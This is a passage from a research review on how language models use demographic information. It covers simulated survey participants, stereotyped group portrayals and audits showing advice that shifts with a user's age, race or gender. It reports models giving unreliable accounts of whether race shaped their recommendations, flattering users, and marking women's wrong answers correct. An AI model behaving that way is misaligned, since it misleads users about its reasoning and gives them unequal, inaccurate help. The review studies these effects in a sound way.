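The failure of the preference summaries also limits what the experiment can show about demographics. The summaries described the answers participants had chosen before and included instructions that most participants still endorsed. This information is far more relevant to a chatbot than someone's age or marital status, yet these models gained nothing from it either. Their failure with demographics therefore doesn't show that demographics are uninformative. A model that could use a summary well might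 also benefit from a demographic line.

The 50-word limit probably made both kinds of information less useful. Someone's education might affect how a model should explain a pension or a diagnosis, but the model can adjust little in 50 words. Kirk and colleagues also did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the leading assistants of late 2026. The experiment does not show whether a demographic prompt improves longer answers from current assistants.

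### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also compared the real participants with GPT-4o role-playing them. The prompts included each person's written instructions and values as well as their demographics, so GPT-4o had much more information than a demographic prompt provides.

In one version, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models as that person would. In the second, it received only the domain, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. The researchers compared its rankings with those of the 497 participants across 1,855 trials.

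They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. As a benchmark, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings in the same trial.

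| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Favourite model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As a benchmark, the participants' own ratings matched their rankings for about 78 per cent of pairs. That is a good deal of inconsistency for two judgments made within minutes of each other.

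Random ranking is too weak a baseline, because participants broadly agreed on which models were better. A fixed ranking that always followed the overall result (per-user, pooled, generic, prompted) would score a τ of about 0.18, calculated from the estimated win rates, and would identify the favourite in just under a third of trials. GPT-4o did somewhat better than this when it read the real conversations. When it held its own conversations, it did worse on τ and about the same on the favourite. The fixed ranking benefits from hindsight, but it uses no information about any individual.

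The study didn't run the simulation without a profile or with another person's profile, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's success came from the participant's own profile. Most of that success may have come from recognising answers most people would like. GPT-4o favoured longer and more specific answers about as strongly as the participants did.

This shared taste may also explain why the simulations reproduced the overall results so well. Their estimates of each model's general popularity had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from the real rankings, though each correlation is based on only four models. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the models in the same order as the participants did. When it read the real ones, it swapped the two fine-tuned models, which participants had also found hard to separate. As with the surveys, the simulations matched the whole group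 closely but predicted individuals poorly. A developer could use such a simulation to spot a model that most people would dislike, but not to decide which model suits a particular user.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which the models were listed, not from misjudging people's preferences. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 45 per cent of trials and the one listed last in 7 per cent. Participants chose each position 23 to 29 per cent of the time. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall results, but it still distorted individual rankings.

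GPT-4o also imitated the participants' conversation poorly. It tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income or remote work, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration to Britain and recent news. The simulated users sounded much more alike than the real ones, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. In a further test, giving GPT-4o the participant's actual opening message to start from did not make its rankings more accurate.

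GPT-5.4 also scored the users' messages from 1 to 10. Real participants averaged 7.3 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.3. Simulated users were far more likely to repeat their demographic details or written preferences word for word, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.4 for real people. They also flattered the assistants more. In conversations with real users, flattery from one side tended to increase flattery from the other, but assistants became slightly less flattering after a simulated user flattered them. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss how sycophancy builds up in real conversations.

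## How models portray demographic groups when asked to speak for them

GPT-4o's simulated participants in PRISM-X sounded more alike than the real participants and repeated their demographic details far more often. These tendencies are easier to study with a role prompt that names only a group, because it gives no other facts about the person. Researchers have measured three kinds of error in the resulting portrayals: exaggeration, flattening of differences within a group, and portrayal of a group as outsiders see it.

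Exaggeration means overstating how much groups differ. Among Americans, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one test they explained up to 67 per cent of the variation in models' answers. Flattening means understating how much members of the same group differ. Models playing non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described using different pronouns and identifying in different ways. An outsider portrayal reflects what other people think of a group instead of what its members say. One model, playing a person with impaired vision, began its answer about immigration by saying that it might not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

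### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Researchers need answers from both a group's members and people imitating them to detect outsider portrayals. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected both for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 3,200 people through Prolific and studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability.

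They gave four models the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America" and collected 100 answers per identity to each question. The models were the mid-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group. Others covered political topics on which the groups tend to differ, or asked for judgments such as whether a message was toxic.

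The researchers first removed words that named the identity from the answers. For one of their six measures, they converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings were close together. They then found the nearest answer by a member of the group and the nearest by an outsider for every model answer, and compared the two average distances. The other measures used word overlap, average distances between all pairs of answers, or ratings on a five-point scale.

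Six measures and four models gave each identity 24 comparisons on the question about life as a member of the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of these for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the outsiders' answers were closer in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The judgment tasks showed no such pattern. The six measures often use the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent evidence, but the counts do show how consistent the result is.

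Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the pattern to the models' training data. People writing online rarely state their identity, and text that mentions a group may well come from an outsider. White people, for example, seldom mention their own race, though others may mention it. This explanation is plausible, but part of the resemblance may come from the task. Group members could answer as themselves, while the models and the outsiders had to play somebody else, and anyone playing a role is likely to stress the trait that defines it.

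The researchers would object to replacing people with models even if the models were accurate. They point to a history of others speaking for disabled people, including studies that used blindfolded sighted people instead of blind participants. A model that imitated a group perfectly would still leave its members out of decisions about whom to listen to.

### Too little variety within groups

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) found that models portray groups with lower social status as less varied than other groups, a bias that people share.

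Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that standard training causes flattening because the loss function rewards a model for producing the likelier text, so they expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same problem. But the standard loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose 60 per cent of writers continue a sentence one way and 40 per cent another. A model that assigns probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 90 and 10 per cent has an average loss of 0.98. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of writers who choose each continuation.

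Later training is a more likely cause, because developers then reward the answers that raters prefer. The researchers suspect that this training made the two GPT models' portrayals especially flat. If so, how much a model flattens groups depends on how its developer trained it, and results from 2023 are a poor guide to how much current models do it.

### Stereotyped wording

Researchers can also look for stereotypes in the words a model uses, usually with a method from *Marked Personas* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Linguists call a group "marked" when people tend to mention that someone belongs to it, and "unmarked" when they treat it as the default. Researchers ask a model to describe people from marked and unmarked groups, then find the words that appear significantly more often in descriptions of a marked group. If "resilience" appeared in 40 of 100 descriptions of Black women but only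 5 of 100 descriptions of white men, it would probably count as a marked word. Cheng and colleagues found more stereotypes in descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in those people wrote from the same prompts.

Lutz and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, and versions of OLMo 2 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. The researchers varied how the prompt conveyed the identity:

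- with a label, such as "a Hispanic woman"
- with a category and a label, such as "a person of gender 'female'"
- with only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

They also varied the prompt's format by telling the model to be the person, telling it to think of such a person, or presenting the person's attributes as answers in an interview.

Model-written self-descriptions of non-binary people generally had the most marked words and the least variety. Those of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also did worse than those of other racial and ethnic groups. Typical words included "petite" for Asian women, "resilience" for Black people and "salsa" for Hispanic men. White men were also somewhat caricatured, with "computer" and "beer" among their most typical words.

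Some models responded in a different language from the prompt. When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 99 per cent of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with 0.2 per cent for the other groups. When the prompt used a surname or the interview format, the model always wrote its Hispanic self-descriptions in English.

Lutz and colleagues argue that models should not write different self-descriptions for people based on race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that real self-descriptions differ that way. This is a reasonable standard for a writing assistant, but the study did not compare these texts with self-descriptions by real people, which makes the word counts weaker evidence of error. Hispanic people, for example, may well mention Spanish more often than others do. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that not every marked word reflects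 a stereotype.

The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, performed best, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least variety. The same three models stood out when the researchers compared models' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real groups. Random answers had a distance of 0.25 from the groups' answers, OLMo 2 7B averaged 0.13, and the two larger models did worse than random. But Llama 3.3 70B was good at picking the majority's answer, and in 88 per cent of cases it put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on one option. Its poor score therefore reflects a failure to represent the range of opinion within groups more than ignorance of what groups think.

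### Comparing group differences with survey data

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured exaggeration using ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answered as real respondents, based on their profiles. The profiles for the American survey included political views and party. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answers given by people with similar demographics.

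The study compares how much of the variation in answers each attribute explains among real people and in the models. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, while the simulated people differed by 74. Chen and colleagues report that, across both surveys, the models typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups two to four times its real size.

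That last figure is probably too high. The human results come from the full surveys, but the models answered for only about 100 people per question. In samples this small, groups differ by chance even if they don't differ in reality. If N people fall into k groups with no true differences, group membership still explains on average

(k − 1) / (N − 1)

of the variation. For seven political categories and 100 people, this is 6 per cent. On the American survey, the models' typical excess over real people was only 3 to 10 percentage points, so noise may account for much of it. It can't account for the extreme cases, such as the 74-point gap.

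Flattening can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another favour a policy. Even a model that has accurate figures turns this 10-point gap into a 100-point one if it always gives each group's majority answer. If the groups are equally large, membership explains all of the variation in the model's answers, but only 1 per cent of the variation in people's actual views.

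The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins" of people on its survey panel, built from their demographic profiles and earlier answers, and found both errors. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Smith's overview of the project, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

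In Wang, Shan and Ku's survey tests, the open-weight models mostly understated group differences. For example, white respondents were 20 points more likely than Black ones to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven open-weight models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that the models gave to every option. Pew drew a single answer for each person, which, as they point out, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. But Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities, and this did not consistently reduce the exaggeration. The profiles also differed, since Wang, Shan and Ku left out political party. A model may overstate political divisions, which people often write about, and miss less familiar differences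 between religious or ethnic groups. Nobody has yet varied the attributes, questions and scoring in one experiment to see which matters most.

Models can get the average right and still overstate or understate the differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored models separately on how closely they matched each group's answers and how well they recovered the pattern of differences between groups. Across 164 combinations of settings, the median scores were 0.83 and 0.06, respectively. In 157 of the 164, predicting the same survey average for every group was at least as accurate as using the models.

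### Accurate differences and stereotypes

Defenders of demographic role prompts can fairly reply that some group differences are real. A model that gave Black and white Americans the same view of inequality would misrepresent both, so an answer that changes with the group is not in itself a stereotype. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept this point and chose their political topics because they expected identity to matter to them.

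The way to tell an accurate difference from a stereotype is to put the same question to members of both groups and divide the model's gap by the real one. The ratio should be close to 1. The surveys provide examples of accurate, exaggerated, understated and reversed differences:

| Groups and question | Real gap | Models' gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and middle incomes: owning stocks or similar investments | 45 points | 51 points | Roughly accurate |
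| Education levels: government responsibility to provide for people | Under 5 points | 74 points | Exaggerated |
| Black and white Americans: inequality as a federal priority | 20 points | Under 5 points in 7 of 11 models | Understated |
| Catholics and atheists: federal responsibility for retirement income | 34 points | Reversed in 7 of 11 models | Backwards |

Researchers need to compare the spread of answers within each group as well as the gap between groups, because a model could get the averages right and still understate how much people in each group differ. They also need enough respondents to measure the real gap reliably, and recent data, because attitudes change. The Pew answers that Wang, Shan and Ku used date from 2019, so a few of the models' apparent errors might reflect later changes in opinion.

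The profiles and earlier answers given to the language models contained enough information for a much better result. Wang, Shan and Ku fitted a regression to other respondents' answers, using the same inputs. The regression estimated the gap between Black and white respondents at 17 points, close to the actual 20. On the Pew survey, it reproduced 82 per cent of the clear group differences, compared with about 60 per cent for the best language models.

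The regression can also reveal a stereotype. Six of the eleven models portrayed respondents of Mexican origin as less likely than those of English origin to agree that American ancestry is important for being truly American. The actual respondents of Mexican origin were more likely to agree, and the regression reversed none of the differences between these groups. The models' pattern can't have come from these respondents' answers, and probably came from associations in the training text.

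Free text is harder to check because no single number measures how far it differs from what members of a group would write. Researchers can compare a model's text with what members write in response to the same prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did. They can also compare it with outsiders' imitations of the group, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did. Without these human-written texts, researchers can show that a model describes groups differently, but not that its descriptions are false.

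### How far rewording the prompt helps

Using names instead of group labels reduced stereotyped language in both studies that tried it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that authors' names appear next to their own writing more often than group labels do. With names, the models' answers for Black men and women were often closer to those of group members, but still did not fully match them. Names helped less for white men and women. In Lutz and colleagues' study, surnames reduced both marked words and the differences between groups in all five models.

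Part of this improvement may come from names hiding the group from the model. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French and placed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" in Paris. On the survey questions, where models need to know the group, names did not help OLMo 2 7B. Its average distance from real answers was 0.14 with names in every prompt format, but 0.12 with group labels in the interview format.

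The interview format therefore looks like the better choice, since it reduced marked words and brought the models' answers slightly closer to real opinions. However, Lutz and colleagues put all their prompts in the user's message. They expect system prompts would keep models in their roles more reliably, but did not test this.

Making a model's output more random does not restore the missing variety. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes less likely words more common. At 1.4, the model used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because its text had become incoherent. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

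Other changes in wording alter the answers without clearly improving them. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed about 10 per cent of the two Claude models' answers to the American survey, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9 per cent. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1 to 3 per cent. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) also report severe sensitivity to wording and weak results for subgroups among 18 models that predicted Americans' policy opinions.

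Developers who only want a wide range of answers, for instance to find possible problems with a product, may not need demographic labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared demographic labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies that mentioned details like pets and favourite meals. For every model, at least one alternative produced as wide a range of answers as the demographic labels. The biographies usually did best.

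## How answers change when the model knows the user's group

A model that caricatures a group when role-playing its members may still give those members sound advice, so researchers have to audit the advice itself. They ask a model the same question many times, changing only the information about the user, and compare the answers. Social scientists have long used this method to test for discrimination by employers, sending out job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

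Because everything else stays the same, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the information about the user. But an audit has no participants, so nobody has said which answer they prefer. If a model gives shorter explanations to users over 55, an audit will detect the difference, but it can't show whether people over 55 prefer shorter explanations.

An audit can show that a changed answer is a mistake when the right answer doesn't depend on the attribute, as with the health question that Gemma 3 answered yes for men's names and no for women's. Most audits use questions of this kind, so they can detect harm but not benefit. A model that ignored the attribute even when it mattered would get a perfect score.

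### Six ways of telling a model who is asking

Weeber and colleagues ran one of the broadest audits, published in January 2026. They compared six persona cues:

- an explicit statement in the system prompt, such as "The user is female"
- an explicit statement in the user's message, such as "I am female"
- a first name in the system prompt
- a first name in the user's message
- an earlier conversation between a real person and a chatbot, taken from the 2023 PRISM data
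- an earlier conversation written by a language model.

An explicit statement of the user's group in the system prompt is an ordinary demographic prompt with one attribute. Each of the ten personas specified only a gender (three personas), a racial or ethnic group (four) or an age band (three). Each cue had five versions per persona, with different wordings, names or conversations. The names came from North Carolina's voter register, and at least 90 per cent of voters with a given name had the attribute it was meant to signal. The researchers used unisex names for non-binary people, but many men and women also have these names.

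The 1,666 questions included 500 requests for medical, legal, salary, political or benefits advice, and 500 medical claims to judge true or false. Another 500 were posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The remaining 166 were requests to write about a political issue. Seven models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, plus GPT-4o mini) answered every question three times for each version of each cue, producing about 10.5 million responses. All seven are much less capable than the leading assistants of late 2026.

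Two cues can affect answers differently even when their results are highly correlated. The average results under any two cues had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.68 to 0.88 between different models, but the cue correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. If one cue added $8,000 to every salary recommended to an older user and another added nothing, the correlation would stay high because recommendations under both would still be high for surgeons and low for museum guides. The salary questions did have correlations above 0.98, even though one cue produced a gap of nearly $8,000 between age groups and others produced almost none.

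Comparing personas directly shows how much the cues differ. Eight tasks and three attributes (gender, race or ethnicity, and age) give 24 comparisons for each cue. The counts marked "about" come from adding up the significant differences between pairs of personas in the paper's appendix:

| How the model learned the attribute | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
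| Explicit statement in the system prompt | about 10 |
| Real conversation | 9 |
| Name in the user's message | about 4 |
| Synthetic conversation | about 4 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |

With so many responses, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, such as a gap of 0.6 percentage points on the Reddit posts. The results for real conversations also need caution because only five conversations represented each persona and the researchers didn't control their topics. A difference between two groups may therefore only reflect differences between the ten conversations used.

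### How large the changes were

Some of the differences were large enough to matter to a user. These are the main gaps, averaged over all seven models:

| Comparison | Stated in system prompt | Stated in user's message | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary: 55 and over compared with 18 to 34 | +$5,286 | +$7,849 | −$177 (not significant) |
| Told to seek medical care: 55 and over compared with 18 to 34 | +10.5 points | +13.1 points | +0.3 points (not significant) |
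| Told to seek medical care: Black compared with white | +5.3 points | +8.9 points | +1.3 points |
| Told to seek medical care: non-binary compared with male | +3.0 points | +5.1 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
| Told they should receive government benefits: non-binary compared with male | +2.7 points | +7.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict: non-binary compared with male | −2.8 points | −7.1 points | −1.7 points |

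Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models associate age with professional experience and poor health. Those associations are reasonable in general, but they shouldn't affect these answers. In the paper's example of a salary question, the user already gives a degree, three years of relevant work, the job and the city, so the model has no reason to infer experience from age.

Although doctors had checked the medical questions, Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer may sometimes depend on the patient's gender, because extreme tiredness and nausea are heart attack symptoms for many women but may not be an emergency for most men. However, the models gave men and women much the same medical advice. Their advice differed by age, by race and for non-binary users, and the heart attack example doesn't justify the differences by race or for non-binary users.

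The models treated non-binary users differently from men, women or both on six of the eight tasks, mostly when the prompt stated the user's gender. For example, they gave non-binary users more liberal answers to political questions. An audit that included only men and women would have missed most of these differences.

On the Reddit posts, any cue about the user lowered agreement with the forum's verdict, by up to seven points compared with a prompt without one. Adding demographics to a prompt may therefore make some answers less accurate for everyone.

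### Whether the cue matters more than the group

An attribute's effects also depend on how researchers convey it. Real conversations produced significant differences in nine comparisons. Another cue produced the same pattern in only two of those, and it was a different cue each time.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. They limited the audit to Black and white Americans, men and women, and questions about health, pay and the law, but added dialect as a fourth kind of cue by rewriting the user's question in African American English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

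For each question, they subtracted the model's answer without a cue from its answer with one. This removes the differences between questions that raised the correlations in the other audit. The changes for Black users and white users under the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with only 0.66 for the same group under different cues. Mentioning a Black user's name changed the answers in almost the same way as mentioning a white user's name, while a name and a dialect changed them in less similar ways.

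Part of this contrast may come from how the changes were calculated. Every comparison subtracts the same answers, those given without a cue, so random error in those answers affects both sets of results and raises the correlation between them. The results for names average over many names, whereas each question had only one dialect version, so the dialect results are noisier, which would lower their correlation with the other results. It is harder to explain in this way why the direction of the group differences also changed with the cue.

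Across three models and three topics, at least two cues led to significantly opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured in eight of the nine cases for race, and in eight of the nine for gender. Testing only one cue would have led to a different direction from the majority of cues in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but these figures show that a single-cue audit can establish little.

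Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a cue can fail to convey the attribute. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99 per cent of the time from an explicit statement, but less than 2 per cent from a conversation. Second, a cue brings other information with it. Dialect changes the grammar of the question, and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice, presumably because of the wording itself.

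The results for explicit statements are the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to put attributes in a prompt, because a demographic prompt states them explicitly. The weak effects of names don't show that such a prompt would be harmless.

### System prompts and user messages

Weeber and colleagues found about half as many significant differences when the attribute was in the system prompt as when it was in the user's message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, had found the opposite. They tested six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptions, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message.

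In one experiment, the model described a group of people to the user, for instance a heterosexual person to a Christian, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the description was. System prompts produced more bias in every model, and the gap grew with model size. In the other experiment, the model ranked groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. The system prompt only sometimes moved the rankings further from those produced without a user description.

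Weeber and colleagues think user messages had more influence in their study because they come later, just before the question. They also suggest that a model may take a user's mention of their own gender as a request to use it. Neumann and colleagues note that developers train models to give system prompts priority. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them separately. Most of the wordings in the 2026 audit also changed from "I am" to "The user is" when the statement moved to the system prompt, so position was not the only difference. The safest reading is that either position can change the answers, and that developers should test the one they intend to use. Users have more reason to worry about system prompts, because they usually can't see them.

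### Several attributes at once

Real demographic prompts usually list several attributes, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 real accounts of emotional experiences, attributing each to users with 315 different combinations of age, gender and culture. An automatic scorer rated the empathy of the replies. For Llama 3 70B, adding a culture on its own changed the score for emotional reaction by an average of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the prompt also contained an age and gender, the change was only 0.03. A few effects reversed direction, though these were tiny.

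Other combinations increase the effect. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had users ask what salary to request in a job interview in Denver. The researchers varied the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status across five fields and two seniority levels, and collected 30 answers for each combination from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

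Of the 400 comparisons between pairs of users, 111 (27.8 per cent) showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Where there were differences, the recommended amount to ask for was often lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates. When the researchers combined the attributes with the highest and lowest recommendations, a "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

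Weeber and colleagues found a gap of only about $800 between men and women, which was not significant. Much of the difference from the Denver study probably comes from the questions. Users in the Denver study gave their field and whether the job was junior or senior, but not their qualifications, which leaves a model more room to guess these from associations with the group. Neither study can show what salary a user should request, since asking for too much can also go wrong. But suggesting a lower figure for the same job only because of the user's sex is hard to defend as personalisation.

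The same study shows that a test of knowledge can miss such effects. When Sorokovikova and colleagues had the models answer exam questions under a persona, the persona made almost no difference. When they instead told the models who the user was and asked them to mark the user's answer, some models accepted women's answers as correct significantly more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. This would leave a woman revising for an exam with more uncorrected mistakes.

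User attributes can also affect tasks other than advice. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports that 800 AI-generated websites differed significantly depending on signals of the developer's age and gender, in ways the stated requirements did not call for.

### Recommendations that follow the user's race

University and neighbourhood recommendations are harder to judge, because some users want their background to count. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, generated about 120,000 requests for such recommendations, for chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or a mention of something associated with the group, and the rest gave no indication. The researchers used official statistics to calculate what share of people in each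 recommended place belonged to the user's group.

Explicit statements of race had a strong effect for everyone except white users. Hints had a smaller effect, and dialect alone often had none. The researchers also asked each model afterwards whether race had influenced its recommendations. When a request gave no indication of race, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were on average 12.5 per cent Black. For Black users, the average was 35.6 per cent when the model's later answer was yes and 15.9 per cent when it was no. The increase from 12.5 to 15.9 per cent is small but significant, so users can't rely on a model's own account of whether it used their race.

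The models' reasons also followed stereotypes. When race was apparent only from dialect, they emphasised buses and the subway to Black users and car access to Asian users, although everyone had described the same transport needs. When the request stated race, they emphasised science and engineering programmes to Asian students and agricultural programmes to Black students.

Leaving race out removed the stereotypes, but the recommendations then closely matched those for white users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their group. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should take identity into account only when the user wants it to, and should say when it has done so. Their measure can't show that anyone preferred the adapted list, since a Black student may not want to attend a university with more Black students. But a user who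 writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is at least asking the model to consider race, which isn't the case when a developer adds a line of demographics to the system prompt.

### The case for adapting

Ignoring every attribute would also produce bad answers. A child who asks how vaccines work needs a simpler explanation than an adult, and age or sex can change what a symptom means. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out that the law sometimes treats groups differently too. The American military draft, for example, applies only to men. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when a good answer requires telling groups apart.

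Weeber and colleagues make the broader claim in their introduction that adapting to demographic groups makes a chatbot more helpful, citing *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). That paper doesn't test the claim. It contains no demographic prompts, and neither people nor a language model judged whether the answers were helpful.

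Tan and colleagues instead gave each of 100 very active users a small set of additional weights for Llama 2 7B, trained on that user's own history. They scored the output automatically against what the user had done or written. On film tagging, for example, the personal weights raised accuracy from 47.8 to 60.0 per cent. On writing tasks, such as titling academic papers, the score measured how many words and phrases the output shared with the user's own text. These results support learning from a person's past behaviour, consistent with the training studies described earlier, but they provide no evidence about age, gender or race. Kirk and colleagues had users judge the answers themselves, and found no clear benefit from the demographic prompt.

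Better evidence for a narrower kind of adaptation comes from models that process speech. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models. They wrote one answer for children and one for adults to each of 521 questions, and told each model to use the style that suited the speaker. A language model then classified each reply as suited to a child or an adult.

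When the prompt stated the user's age in text, almost all the models adapted readily to children, but they did much less well with adults. Given written questions, only three of the eight chose the adult style more than 77 per cent of the time, and one chose it only 35 per cent of the time. When the models had to judge age from the voice alone, they shifted towards the child's style regardless of who was speaking, so their apparent success with children was not really adaptation.

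The researchers defined the adult style as professional and expert and the child's style as friendly and playful, so a friendly answer to an adult counted as a failure, even though many adults would not mind one. The experiment shows that models can follow an instruction to suit an age group, but not whether people in that group liked the result.

Stating the user's age also increased stereotyping. In a separate test, the models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical reply to a speaker, without being told to consider age. A balanced model would choose each half of the time. Stating the speaker's age in text raised the share of stereotypical choices by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 points for young ones. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, the share for elderly speakers rose from 53 to 85 per cent. Stating the age helped models suit their explanations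 to children but also made them stereotype older people more, so a developer can't assume that a model will use an attribute only where it helps.

### A test of relevance

Ambilduke and colleagues accept demographic adaptation only when the user asks for it, a rule they base on work by Kantharuban and colleagues. The rule works well for matters of taste and identity, such as where to live, but it is too strict for facts that the user may not know are relevant. A woman who asks about nausea and exhaustion may need advice tailored to her sex but is unlikely to request it.

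A more general test is to keep everything the user has said, swap the attribute, and consider whether a competent adviser would now answer differently for a reason they could defend to the user. In symbols, write best(q, x, a) for the best answer to question q from a user who has said x and has attribute a. The attribute is relevant if

best(q, x, a) ≠ best(q, x, a′)

for some other value a′. Including x is important, because an attribute often stands in for something the user has already said. Age might help a model to guess how much experience someone has, but it adds nothing once the user has given the number of years.

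What counts as a defensible reason is the harder part. Wang and colleagues distinguish differences based on facts, such as who is subject to a law, from those based on values and those based only on correlations. A fact about the individual's situation is usually a good reason, but a tendency in the person's group is usually not. Applied to the cases above, the test gives these results:

| Question | Attribute | Relevant? |
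|---|---|---|
| Does the American draft apply to me? | Gender | Yes, because the law differs |
| Do exhaustion and nausea need urgent care? | Sex | Yes, because they can indicate a heart attack in women |
| How do vaccines work? | Being a child | Yes, because a child may not follow an adult explanation |
| What salary should I ask for, given my job and experience? | Age or gender | No |
| Which universities should I consider? | Race | Only if the user wants it to count |
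| Was I at fault in this argument? | Gender | Usually not |

Local customs are a less clear case. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between a custom and a personal preference in situations such as whether to take off one's shoes in someone's home. The characters' countries shifted the choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for their ages and 0.7 per cent for their genders. This order is roughly right, since customs vary by country. But when the researchers surveyed people in five countries, participants agreed least about situations in their own culture. Even where an attribute is relevant, a model should therefore describe the custom without assuming that the user wants to follow it.

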